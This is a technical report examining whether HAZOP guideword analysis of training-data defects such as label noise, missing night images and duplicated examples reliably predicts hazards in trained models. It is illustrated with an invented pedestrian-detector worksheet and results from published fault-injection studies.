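# Whether training data defects map cleanly onto downstream model hazards

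## How a guideword study is applied to training data

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team method for finding how a design could go wrong, ideally before anyone builds it. The team takes the design one section at a time, uses a short list of prompt words to think of ways that section could depart from its intent, and records what each departure could cause. Chemical companies have used the method for about half a century. Safety engineers have begun to apply it to training data, the examples developers use to build machine-learning models. They list the ways a dataset could differ from what its makers intended and the dangerous behaviour they expect each difference to cause in the finished model.

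A data deviation is a possible departure of the training data from what their makers intended, and it becomes a defect once it is actually present. A model hazard is a behaviour of the trained model that can lead to harm in the system around it, such as a car. In a plant, engineers can use well-understood chemistry and mechanics to trace a deviation to its consequence. It is less obvious how to trace a data deviation to a model hazard when a training run lies between them.

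### HAZOP in a process plant

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company, developed the method in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, ICI had concluded that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who sat on the team, so it wanted a formal procedure. Other chemical firms widely adopted the method after the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people.

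A study needs an accurate description of the design. For a plant this is usually the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the pipes, valves, vessels and control loops. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. The team divides the design into nodes, sections small enough to have one clear purpose. A node might be a length of pipe and the vessels at its ends.
2. The designer states the intent of the node: what it should do, and within what limits.
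3. The team picks a parameter, a property on which the intent depends, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with a guideword. "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow".
4. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it, and which safeguards already exist.
5. If the safeguards look too weak for the likelihood and the consequence together, the team records an action and the name of the person responsible for it. Then it moves to the next guideword.

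The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), calls a node a "part" and a parameter a "property". It gives seven basic guidewords. The right-hand column below applies them to a pipe that carries fuel.

| Guideword | Meaning | In a fuel line |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No fuel arrives |
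| More | Quantitative increase | Fuel flows too fast |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Fuel flows too slowly |
| As well as | Qualitative addition | Water arrives with the fuel |
| Part of | Qualitative reduction | One component of a blend is missing |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Fuel runs back to the supply tank |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different liquid arrives |

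Four more guidewords, "early", "late", "before" and "after", deal with timing and sequence. IEC arranges guidewords and parameters in a matrix, where some cells stay empty because some pairs, such as "reverse temperature", don't describe anything that could happen.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes a typical team of five to eight members, led by an independent chair. The others include the engineers who designed the process and its instruments and, preferably, the person who will run the plant. Their main task is to find problems, and the Department advises them to postpone any solution that does not come quickly and continue the study.

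ASEMS Online gives a short worked example in which a tanker refuels a ship at sea. A pump moves fuel from the tanker through pipework and a flexible hose into the ship's tank at 500 litres a minute. The line has a filter, and there are hand-operated valves on both sides of the pump. The whole line from tanker to ship is the node, its intent is to transfer fuel to the ship, and the deviation is "no flow".

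The worksheet lists three possible causes of the deviation. The first is a closed valve on the inlet side of the pump. The pump then runs dry, which could damage it and let fuel leak into the sea, where it could burn if anything ignites it. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button close at hand, and the recommendation is an automatic cut-out for dry running. The second cause is a closed valve on the outlet side. The pump then overheats because the fuel has nowhere to go, and it may leak if nobody intervenes. Crews normally keep that valve open, so the recommendation is only a checklist that covers valve positions. The third cause is dirt in the line or the filter, which would have the same effect as a closed outlet valve. This is unlikely because the fuel is clean, so no action is recommended.

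One deviation has several causes, and its consequence depends on which one produced it. The team can tell the causes apart because it knows how a pump behaves when starved and when blocked.

The guideword does not determine the consequence either. A sample study from the New South Wales Department of Planning covers a fictitious unit that distils kerosene out of waste solvent. In its worksheet, the entry for low flow and zero flow in the feed line is "not a problem", because the heating equipment can withstand the hotter column and the temperature controller adjusts the gas supply to the furnace. However, low flow in the loop of hot oil that heats the column makes the furnace overheat, because less heat reaches the column and the same controller opens the gas valve further. The two entries have the same guideword, parameter and plant but different consequences because the pipes are in different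 positions, and an engineer can work out each consequence by following the drawing from one component to the next.

People who use HAZOP do not claim that it proves a system is safe. The New South Wales Department of Planning notes that a team has to assume the causes of a deviation or agree on them by judgement. ASEMS Online lists as a disadvantage that the method concentrates on single failures and can miss combinations of events. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) warn in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* that, because the method rests on heuristics but has a formal structure, practitioners can wrongly believe they have covered everything.

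### What happens in training

Supervised training starts from examples. Each example pairs an input, say a photograph, with a label, which is the answer the developers want for that input. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. (Machine-learning texts often call the weights "parameters". They have nothing to do with the parameters of a HAZOP.)

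Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until its outputs agree with the labels. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each disagreement, and the training program looks for weights *w* that make the average over all *n* examples small:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and f_w(xᵢ) is the model's output. The program takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and moves to the next batch, usually passing through the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies what a pedestrian looks like, so the finished model follows whatever rule the search found while lowering the average loss. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a rule that a person would find sensible from one that merely fits the training data.

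A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of a model's quality, since a large model can memorise them. Developers therefore set aside some examples before training, called held-out test data, and score the model on those. Good performance on inputs not used in training is called generalisation. Developers usually draw the test data at random from the same collection as the training examples, so the test shares any gap or peculiarity in that collection. A good score is therefore little evidence of how the model will perform on kinds of input that the collection lacks.

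The trained weights also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, typically the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a developer changes only the seed, the same data will normally produce different weights.

Many models are also trained more than once. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. A carmaker might buy a general image model and fine-tune it on its own street scenes. Either dataset can then contain a deviation, and the carmaker may have no access to the first one.

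### A worksheet for a pedestrian detector

HAZOP can be applied to data as well as pipes. IEC counts data and software among the "material" that a study can examine, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, already use an extended form of HAZOP for systems with learned components. The guidewords have to be adapted to a new field, though, and Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, points out that there is no systematic method for doing this, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

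The following case and its figures are invented. A carmaker is developing a detector that classifies sections of the image from a camera behind the windscreen as "pedestrian" or "background". When the detector reports a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, the vehicle brakes. The training set will consist of 200,000 labelled image sections from city driving.

The team works from a description of how the dataset is made instead of a piping diagram. The nodes are the stages of that process: recording the footage, selecting images from it, labelling them, and splitting off the held-out test data. The intent is that every label is correct, three in ten images come from night driving, and pedestrians appear everywhere people in the city walk, including kerbs and the gaps between parked cars as well as crossings.

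The team then works through the matrix. "No" applied to labels means that nobody labelled the images. "More" applied to the number of images could mean many near-copies of one scene, recorded while the car was stopped at a red light. "Part of" applied to labels might mean that the annotators marked people in full view but skipped those half hidden by a van. "Reverse" applied to labels means that pedestrians are labelled as background and background as pedestrians. "Reverse" has no sensible meaning for the number of night images, so the team leaves that cell empty.

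Three of the deviations need a closer look. In the first, "other than" applies to the labels, and annotators have marked some pedestrians as background. These errors are random, regardless of what the picture shows. In the second, "less" applies to night images, and the dataset has fewer of them than intended. In the third, "as well as" applies to image content. Each picture contains a real, correctly labeled pedestrian, as the team requested, but nearly every one also shows the stripes of a marked crossing, which the team did not request.

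On a first pass, the team's worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Labels, "other than": some pedestrians marked as background, at random | Annotators work fast and press the wrong key | Detector treats some pedestrians as background; vehicle does not brake for them | A second annotator checks a sample of the labels |
| (b) Night images, "less": far fewer than three in ten | Recording cars drove mainly during office hours | Detector misses pedestrians at night; vehicle does not brake for them | Count of images by time of day before training starts |
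| (c) Image content, "as well as": nearly every pedestrian photographed at a marked crossing | Staff selected footage from busy junctions, where pedestrians are easy to find | Detector is somewhat less accurate away from crossings; vehicle may brake late there | Reviewers look through a sample of images |

The sheet is plausible, and a project manager could act on it. The team might put row (a) at the top of its list, because a wrong label contradicts the intent outright, and row (c) at the bottom, because every image in it would pass inspection on its own. The first two columns are fairly reliable, because anyone can count the night images and check the recording schedule to see when the cars were on the road.

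The consequence column is a different kind of claim because it predicts the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist. An engineer can explain why a closed inlet valve damages the fuel pump by describing what happens inside a pump without liquid, and could demonstrate it on a spare one. For row (b), the team would probably say that a detector trained on few night images has had little practice at night. That may well be true, but as it stands it is an analogy with how people learn. The defect leads to the braking failure through training, which starts from random weights and searches for values of a very large number of them that give a low average error over 200,000 examples. The team has no drawing of the resulting model that it could follow from one component to the next, as an engineer can follow the hot oil to the furnace.

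The HAZOP literature gives reasons to doubt whether the carmaker's team can justify its entries in the consequence column. According to the IEC, a study's value depends on how completely and accurately the design is represented. The team has a good representation of its dataset but very little of what a model will learn from it. Mocellin and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for laboratory research, where established process knowledge is lacking and the outcome of an experiment is unclear beforehand. They were writing about chemistry, but a training run fits the same description.

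## The assumption stated exactly, and who makes it

The carmaker's worksheet pairs each fault in the training data with a fault on the road. Anyone who fills in such a sheet assumes that each data deviation causes an identifiable model hazard, and that each such hazard traces back to a deviation. Safety engineers seldom write down this assumption, which this report calls a clean mapping. It combines several claims, each of which could be false on its own. For example, an experiment could show that random labelling errors do little harm without showing whether the harm from a shortage of night images occurs at night.

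### Six premises

| Premise | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Every deviation changes behaviour that matters for safety | Add the deviation and retrain. Does any dangerous behaviour change? |
| Proportion | A larger deviation does more harm | Mislabel 2%, then 10%, then 20% of the pedestrians. Do the misses increase each time? |
| Locality | The harm appears in the subject matter of the defect | Remove night images. Do the extra errors occur at night? |
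| Determination | The data fix the outcome, whatever the rest of the training | Retrain on the same data with another seed or another type of model. Is the hazard the same? |
| Separability | Each deviation acts alone, so a hazard traces to one | Add two deviations separately, then together. Does the joint harm equal the sum? |
| Coverage | No hazard arises without a deviation | Train on data that match the stated intent in full. Do any hazards remain? |

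Most of these tests use data-fault injection, which means putting a known defect into the training data, retraining the model and measuring what changes.

A little notation makes the claims sharper. Write h(D, c) for how often a model shows some dangerous behaviour, say missed pedestrians per thousand encounters, when developers train it on dataset D with other choices c. Those choices include the type of model, the loss function and the random seed. If a deviation turns D into D′, its effect is

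Δ = h(D′, c) − h(D, c)

The effect premise is that Δ is nonzero for at least one dangerous behaviour. Determination means that h is the same for every c, so the formula doesn't need c. Separability means that the Δ of two deviations together is the sum of their individual Δs.

To trace a hazard back to a deviation, engineers need different deviations to have different consequences, as well as effects that add up. Suppose two deviations both lead to missed pedestrians at night. Even if the two effects add up perfectly, an engineer who sees only the missed pedestrians can't tell which deviation caused them.

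In the strong version of the assumption, all six premises hold. A team could then use its worksheet both to predict hazards from deviations and to trace hazards back to the deviations that caused them. In the weak version, a deviation only raises the probability of some hazard H.

P(H | deviation) > P(H | no deviation), for at least one H

The probability here ranges over all the training runs the developers might reasonably have carried out. The weak version is probably true of most deviations a team would bother to write down. But it doesn't name the hazard, so it is very hard to refute. If mislabelled pedestrians turn out to cause no extra misses, they might still cause false alarms. The weak version gives a carmaker a reason to want clean data, but doesn't help it choose between a month of relabelling and a month of recording at night.

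### Worksheets for learned systems

None of the papers discussed below asserts the strong version. They come closest in their tables, where each row has room for one deviation and one consequence.

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues proposed a method called HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) and tried it on an underwater robot that has to find its dock and steer into it. A model detects and locates objects in the robot's camera images. HILLS divides the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning component (data collection, labelling, training settings, deployment), and the inside of the model.

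At the life-cycle level, one row lists "low prediction accuracy" as the consequence of "wrong label" and gives users' labelling mistakes as the cause. Another lists the same consequence for "incapable label", which means that nobody can label part of the data. Anyone who writes these rows accepts the effect premise, because the first is true only if wrong labels lower accuracy. They don't have to accept locality, because accuracy is an average over the whole test and "low" does not identify the scenes in which the robot will go wrong. A reader also can't infer the deviation from low accuracy, since both deviations lead to it.

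Qi and colleagues call low accuracy a "latent hazard" because it cannot lead directly to an accident. The robot first has to do something dangerous, such as follow an erratic path into an unsafe area. The method therefore needs links between its levels, which they take from the guidewords. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the life-cycle level both contain "no", so a team should consider whether the two are causally related. They also link guidewords when one includes the other, as "no" includes "part of", or when the two have similar meanings.

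It isn't obvious why problems that share a guideword should be causally connected inside a robot. Wrong labels could leave the robot unable to find its dock, so a problem under "wrong" could cause one under "no". The direction of the links is also unclear. The linking rule is to look to the higher level for the cause of a lower-level problem, but elsewhere the authors attribute hazards of the whole system to lower-level problems, such as inaccurate labels.

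Qi and colleagues concede part of this. They acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause, so the links cover only what they call the "ideal case", in which the words are identical. They concede this about links between levels, but not about individual rows such as the one from wrong labels to low accuracy.

They also sketch a numerical alternative, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects in which each arrow comes with conditional probabilities. It would suit the weak version well, because one effect can have many causes and each cause only shifts the odds. But the published fragment covers a few security threats, its probabilities are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from expert knowledge of the system. Qi and colleagues describe using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

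The HILLS paper changes its position on coverage partway through. It describes HAZOP in general as assuming that a problem can only arise from a deviation from the intended design, which is the coverage premise almost word for word. It then drops that assumption for learned components, saying that a model may perform badly even after a team has analysed every possible deviation in its development. HILLS therefore has a third level that deals with the model's internal structure.

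*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) is more specific. It examines a model that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of hypertension. The training data came from real clinical records, with over 42,000 rows and more than 14,000 types of entry. For a typical type of entry, over half the values were missing.

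The published extract concentrates on body mass index (BMI). Under "more", the dataset contains too many patients with a high BMI, and the predicted effect is lower accuracy for patients with a low BMI. Under "no", an ethnic group is absent, and the model is inadequately trained for that group. Both rows depend on locality, because the gap in the data and the harm concern the same group of patients. Under "part of", some records lack a BMI, and the effect depends on how the developers fill in the missing values. Determination does not hold in that row, because a choice made after data collection helps decide the outcome.

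Ryan Conmy and colleagues also drop the effect premise, noting that not every feature in the data affects safety. They could not analyse 14,000 features by hand, so they trained a first set of models, measured which features mattered most to the predictions, and applied the guidewords to those. Part of their analysis therefore rests on measurements of trained models, which the carmaker's team did not have. But Conmy's team did not test the rows by altering the data and retraining.

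Each row leads to one of two hazards. The model either flags a healthy patient, who may then receive unnecessary medication, or misses a patient who needs treatment. A clinician who discovers a missed patient would learn very little about which row was responsible.

### Lost data properties

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) covers all kinds of data in safety-related systems, from railway signal layouts to training sets. The Club is a professional network for people who work on such systems. Its guidance lists 24 properties that data may need, including completeness, accuracy and timeliness. According to the guidance, hazards typically arise from the loss of one of these properties.

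That sounds like the strong version, but the foreword to the same document says, "Strictly speaking, data can neither cause nor prevent harm." The two statements are compatible if a lost property becomes hazardous only through the system that uses the data. Similarly, the Club defines loss relative to intended use, since data that are timely for one purpose may be too old for another. Users of the guidance must link each risk to particular data and particular properties, which presupposes some ability to trace risks to data. But they must also identify unintended interactions and investigate emergent effects, and there would be little need for either if every deviation acted alone.

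The previous edition, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), includes a table of 38 accidents and incidents that lists the data properties lost in each. By a simple count, 31 of them involved the loss of two or more properties. The entry for the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, lists consistency, availability and timeliness. The entry for the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter lists only consistency, because two software teams had used different units.

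This count is weak evidence against separability. The Club chose the cases arbitrarily, and it doesn't present them as failures of training data. Some of the properties also overlap. For the 2006 Comair crash, in which the crew tried to take off from the wrong runway, the table lists both timeliness and completeness, but out-of-date airport charts could account for both.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club has more direct evidence on coverage. In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, it describes a 2020 HAZOP that used the Club's own guidewords. The facilitator realised that the team had missed certain failure modes. In some of these, the system correctly detected and rejected bad data, but nobody had considered what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. In an earlier edition, the Club also said that most of the hazards identified so far for some "very heavily data-driven systems"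 were societal, system-level or algorithmic, and so outside the scope of guidance on data.

### Burton's causal chain

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts several steps where the worksheets have one. He adapts a standard model from dependability engineering, in which faults lead to errors and errors to failures. Applied to the carmaker's shortage of night images, his chain might run like this:

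1. **Cause.** The training data or the design of the model has a limitation. The dataset contains too few night images.
2. **Insufficiency.** The trained model has a weakness that produces errors on certain inputs. It separates dark clothing poorly from a dark background.
3. **Triggering condition.** An input exposes the weakness. Someone in a black coat steps onto an unlit road.
4. **Error.** The model gives a wrong output, "background".
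5. **Failure.** Later processing does not compensate for the error, and the vehicle does not brake.

The carmaker's worksheet goes directly from the first step to the last, but each step in between depends on things the dataset does not contain, such as how often people in black coats cross unlit roads. Later processing also matters a great deal, because the vehicle could compare the camera's output with radar or ignore a pedestrian's disappearance from a single frame. Burton points out that such processing may filter out scattered errors, while consecutive ones may be harder to detect. Two detectors with the same average error rate could therefore lead to very different rates of failure to brake.

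Burton applies the chain to a pedestrian detector of his own. These are some of the rows from his analysis:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification; limits on human oversight |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated output scores |
| False negatives | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input |
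| False negatives | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification; limits on human oversight |
| False positives | Lack of generalisation | A shift between training conditions and use |

(Underspecification is the condition in which the training data and procedure admit many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use.)

The table describes a many-to-many relation, since one insufficiency, lack of generalisation, appears with three kinds of error and more than one cause. Some of the causes are not in the data. Uncalibrated scores and sensitivity to small changes are properties of the model, and the suggested remedies for them change how developers train or adjust it. Burton does not hold the coverage premise, at least if the premise is about deviations in data.

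Another row lists spurious correlations in the training data as the cause of false positives. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in use, such as the carmaker's link between crossing stripes and pedestrians. If a detector relied on the stripes, it might well report pedestrians on empty crossings, which is the error in Burton's row. It might also miss people who cross elsewhere, which is closer to what the carmaker's team wrote. A team that records only one of these errors could easily test for the wrong one.

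Burton wanted the standards then in preparation, including ISO PAS 8800 for road vehicles, to refer to a causal model of this kind. He adds that engineers still have to establish how causes lead to insufficiencies and then to failures, partly by judgement and partly by measuring statistical correlations. The claim is better expressed as a chain than as a single row, but the evidence for each link still has to be found.

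### From known physics to a training run

In a plant, the drawing and known physics provide the evidence for most links before the team meets. A pump that overheats against a closed valve today will do so again tomorrow. Less cooling usually means a higher temperature, and an engineer can look up any threshold, such as a boiling point. The premises don't always hold even in a plant. Low flow in the solvent unit's feed line is harmless, for example, but the team could work that out in advance.

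The Mars orbiter is a similar case, although the fault was in data. A number in the wrong unit went into software with fixed rules, and anyone with the code could recalculate the result. Training data are different because they help to determine the rules. In its simplest form, one step of training changes the weights as follows:

w_new = w − η · (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ( f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The sum runs over the m examples in the batch, η sets the step size, and ∇ℓ gives how the loss on one example would respond to a small change in each weight. Nothing in the procedure reserves separate weights for day and night, so a single night image can alter weights that the model also uses by day. The contribution of a mislabelled example also depends on the weights when it is processed, and therefore on every example before it.

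Defects in different examples can interact even though the loss is a sum over examples, because the weights that minimise a sum are not the sum of the weights that minimise its parts. Whether they do depends on details such as the loss function. Proportion and separability both hold exactly for a model that consists of one number, fitted to 100 readings by minimising squared error. The best number is the mean, so a reading that is 10 too high raises it by 0.1, one that is 20 too high raises it by 0.2, and the two together raise it by 0.3.

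If the loss is the absolute error, the best number is the median. If the faulty reading was already above the median, raising it by 10 or by 1,000 doesn't change the median. Only the loss function differs from the first case, so determination fails even in a model with one weight. A detector with millions of weights has no such formula, and the carmaker's team can't tell in advance whether a given defect will behave more like the first case or the second.

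### The defence of HAZOP as a prompt

A HAZOP practitioner could fairly object that nobody claimed a one-to-one mapping, because the guidewords are meant to prompt discussion. Molloy (2022), who adapts safety analysis to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and similar machines, also calls them "prompts". Qi and colleagues call them a means of brainstorming, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues used them "as inspiration for possible issues". Causes and consequences are many-to-many in plants as well. For example, "no flow" in the ship's fuel line had three possible causes with different consequences. On this view, a row is useful if it leads someone to count the night images, even if the predicted consequence is wrong.

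This is a good defence of the deviation column. Much of HAZOP's value is in finding deviations that a team would otherwise have overlooked, and that requires none of the six premises. But supporters of this defence give up effect, since some rows will turn out to be harmless. They also give up determination and separability, since they accept that other conditions matter and that causes combine, and coverage, since a discussion can always miss something.

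Locality and proportion are harder to give up, because the team uses the consequence column to make decisions. If the carmaker's team writes "misses pedestrians at night", it will test the detector at night. If the missing images cause errors by day instead, the detector will pass the night test and the team will be falsely reassured. The team relies on proportion when it decides how much of a defect to tolerate. A limit of 2% wrong labels makes sense only if 1% does less harm than 5%. The team's priorities depend on a broader form of this assumption, that defects that look worse in the data also do more damage. That is why the team ranked random labelling errors first and the marked crossings last.

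Both premises can be probabilistic. A shortage of night images then only has to make misses at night more likely, and a larger shortage has to make them more likely still. This is weaker than a clean mapping but much stronger than the weak version, because it specifies which hazard becomes more likely. It also requires a little determination, since the direction of the effect has to survive ordinary retraining. If the direction reversed with every new seed, the row would describe only one model and would be useless for planning the next dataset.

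Other uses of the worksheet require further assumptions. A carmaker needs to assume coverage if it shows the completed sheet to a regulator as evidence that its data hold no other dangers. An investigator needs to assume separability to trace a collision back to a single row.

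## Large defects with small effects: label noise, missing data and duplicates

The carmaker's team ranked random labelling errors first. Wrong labels in training data, known as label noise, are also a good test of the premises of effect and proportion, because researchers can add them in exact amounts. The noise is random if the errors don't depend on the input and are spread evenly across the classes, and structured if they follow a pattern.

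### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested extreme label noise in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For each correctly labelled training image, they added a fixed number of randomly labelled ones, and they kept the test labels correct. They used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks) and ImageNet, which is much larger and has many more classes.

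| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | Over 70% |

For the ImageNet figure, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. In the MNIST case, about 89% of the labels are wrong. Even a perceptron, a very simple network, got 40% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

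Rolnick and colleagues then biased the noise towards particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST. Accuracy stayed close to its level under random noise as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. It fell when the most common wrong label became about as common as the correct one.

The source of the mislabelled images also mattered. Photographs from a different collection, with random CIFAR-10 labels, did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and images of pure static did no visible damage. A HAZOP team would file both under the guide word "as well as", since the dataset contains unintended material, but for static the assumption that the defect has an effect fails, at least for accuracy.

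The network needed more clean examples to tolerate more label noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with 10 random labels per clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean examples, or 22,000 examples in total. With 50 random labels per clean one, it needed about 10,000 clean examples, or 510,000 in total. Below the required number, accuracy was much worse.

The carmaker has a fixed set of 200,000 images. If annotators mislabel 20% of them, it also loses 40,000 correct examples, whereas the experiment never removed any. Rolnick and colleagues argue that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. They also picked the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each level of noise, so a team that kept its usual settings might do worse. For the same quantity of data, clean labels always beat noisy ones in their experiments.

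### Why the correct label wins

Images similar to a handwritten 7 in the MNIST experiment might have 101 labels between them, one clean and 100 random. Each of the ten digits gets about 10 of the random labels, so "7" has about 11 labels in total and every other digit has about 10. A model that picks the most common label for these images is right, even though about 90 of the 101 labels are wrong.

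So much data is needed because a lead of one vote is very small. With 100 random labels, chance can easily give another digit three votes more than its share. With 10,000 random labels and 100 clean ones, the lead grows to 100 votes, while a typical chance fluctuation is only about 30.

Training averages the weight changes over each batch of examples. The changes caused by random wrong labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, which leaves a small net change towards the correct answer. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more tolerant of label noise, which fits this explanation.

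The vote count also gives the limit. Suppose there are K classes and a fraction p of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes. The correct label keeps a share of 1 − p, and each wrong label gets p/(K − 1). The correct label wins if

1 − p > p/(K − 1), which rearranges to p < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels, so the MNIST experiment, at 89%, was just below it. With two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "background", the limit is 50%.

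Real images are often ambiguous. A blurred shape might be a pedestrian with probability 0.7 and a bin with probability 0.3. If the true probability of class k is t, then the probability that the noisy label is k is

q = p/(K − 1) + (1 − p·K/(K − 1)) · t

Below the limit, the bracket is positive, so q rises whenever t rises. The noise brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, so the best guess stays the same.

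Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned this into a theorem. They prove that a classifier trained on noisy labels will approach the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task, without any special treatment of the noise. Their conditions are important:

- The noise is symmetric, meaning that every class has the same error rate and the errors fall evenly over the other classes.
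- The fraction of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K.
- The classifier's estimates of the label probabilities converge on the true ones as the amount of data grows without limit.

Other mathematicians have proved the third condition for some neural networks, given a suitable size and training setup. The condition may not hold for a carmaker's detector, and a result about unlimited data gives no guarantee for 200,000 images. Priebe and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing the condition. Accuracy fell very slowly until the noise approached 90%, so the limit seems a fair guide on these datasets.

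### Six per cent of the labels, and a whole class lost

The argument depends on the wrong labels being spread out. Suppose that one of ten classes makes up 10% of the data, and that annotators have given 60% of its examples the label of one other class. Every other label is correct. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the best possible fit to them misclassifies the entire class, because most of its examples carry the same wrong label.

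| Labels wrong overall | Where the errors are | Correct label's share | Largest wrong share | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Spread evenly over ten classes | 10.9% | 9.9% | Right on every class |
| 6% | 60% of one class, all switched to the same other class | 40% of that class | 60% of that class | Wrong on that whole class |

More data won't help in the second row, because it only makes the model more confident in the wrong majority label. Priebe and colleagues tested a version of this by relabeling a given fraction of every class as the next class in the list. Each correct label then has only one rival, so the theoretical limit on noise drops from 90% to 50%. Their networks tolerated noise up to about that level.

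An affected group can be much smaller than a class. Suppose 1% of the carmaker's 200,000 images show people in wheelchairs, and the labelling instructions don't mention them. Annotators mark 1,200 of these 2,000 images as background. The error rate for the whole dataset is only 0.6%, well below the 2% limit a cautious team might set. A detector that fits the labels well and can tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians will learn to treat wheelchair users as background. A cruder detector that can't tell the two groups apart might classify wheelchair users correctly as pedestrians.

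The carmaker's own row (a) sits somewhere between random and structured. The annotators' slips ignore what the picture shows, but they only go one way, from "pedestrian" to "background", so the noise isn't symmetric. If a fraction b of the pedestrian labels is lost, an image that shows a pedestrian with true probability t gets the label "pedestrian" with probability (1 − b)·t. A detector that reports the more likely label will then report a pedestrian only if

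t > 1 / (2·(1 − b))

With clean labels this threshold is 0.5. If a fifth of the pedestrian labels are wrong, it rises to 0.625. The detector still detects a person in full view, but it classifies someone half hidden by a van, for whom t might be 0.6, as background. If half the labels are wrong, the threshold reaches 1 and the detector detects nobody.

Priebe and colleagues cite an older formula for such one-sided noise, which gives an error rate here of 1.67 times the best attainable in the worst case, where every error concerns an image right at the new threshold. Still, the team's prediction for row (a) was roughly right in direction. The team wrongly expected the harm to fall on "some pedestrians" at random, like the labelling errors, when it falls on the ones who are hard to see.

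### Mislabelled, removed and repeated data compared

A worksheet has to rank different kinds of defect, so it needs evidence from experiments on more than label noise. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021) built a tool that mislabels, deletes or duplicates randomly chosen training examples. They trained seven types of network on each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They repeated each of the 308 configurations 20 times.

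The table gives the accuracy of the best single network when the fault affected 30% of the training data. The best network may differ from cell to cell.

| Fault | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| 30% repeated | 99.0% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 97.1% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| 30% mislabelled | 95.3% | 72.7% | 89.0% |

The same defect, in the same amount, lowers performance by about 4 percentage points on digits and 20 on photographs. Duplicates had no measurable effect on MNIST but lowered performance by 8 points on CIFAR-10, although a duplicate contains no false information. The most harmful defect also varies by dataset. Wrong labels did the most damage on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while on traffic signs missing images hurt the best network more.

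Even that order is unsettled. In *The Fault in Our Data Stars*, a follow-up with a partly different set of networks, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues found that removal did less harm than mislabelling on the same traffic signs. The difference may be due to their comparing each network with its own fault-free version instead of comparing the best networks. Either way, a team would be unwise to adopt a ranking of defects from someone else's dataset.

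Within one kind of fault, more was usually worse. The main exception in the 2021 study was repetition, where duplicating 30% of the data sometimes did more harm than duplicating 50%. Chan and colleagues explain that if a tool duplicates 10% of the images, the network gives those images too much weight, but if it duplicates 99%, the network has in effect gone through the same dataset twice. The assumption that larger defects do more harm therefore fails for duplicates, as an engineer could have predicted. A better parameter for the worksheet would be how uneven the repetition is.

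Chan and colleagues also found that the faults their tool introduced, though evenly spread, harmed some classes more than others. After random removal of 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, cats were the worst affected class, and the networks misclassified them mostly as dogs or frogs. Dogs had been among the hardest classes before the removal but were little affected by it. An engineer therefore could not have predicted from each class's accuracy on clean data which class a general shortage of data would hurt. This is also evidence against locality, but only mild evidence, because an evenly spread defect has no obvious subject matter to which the harm could be confined.

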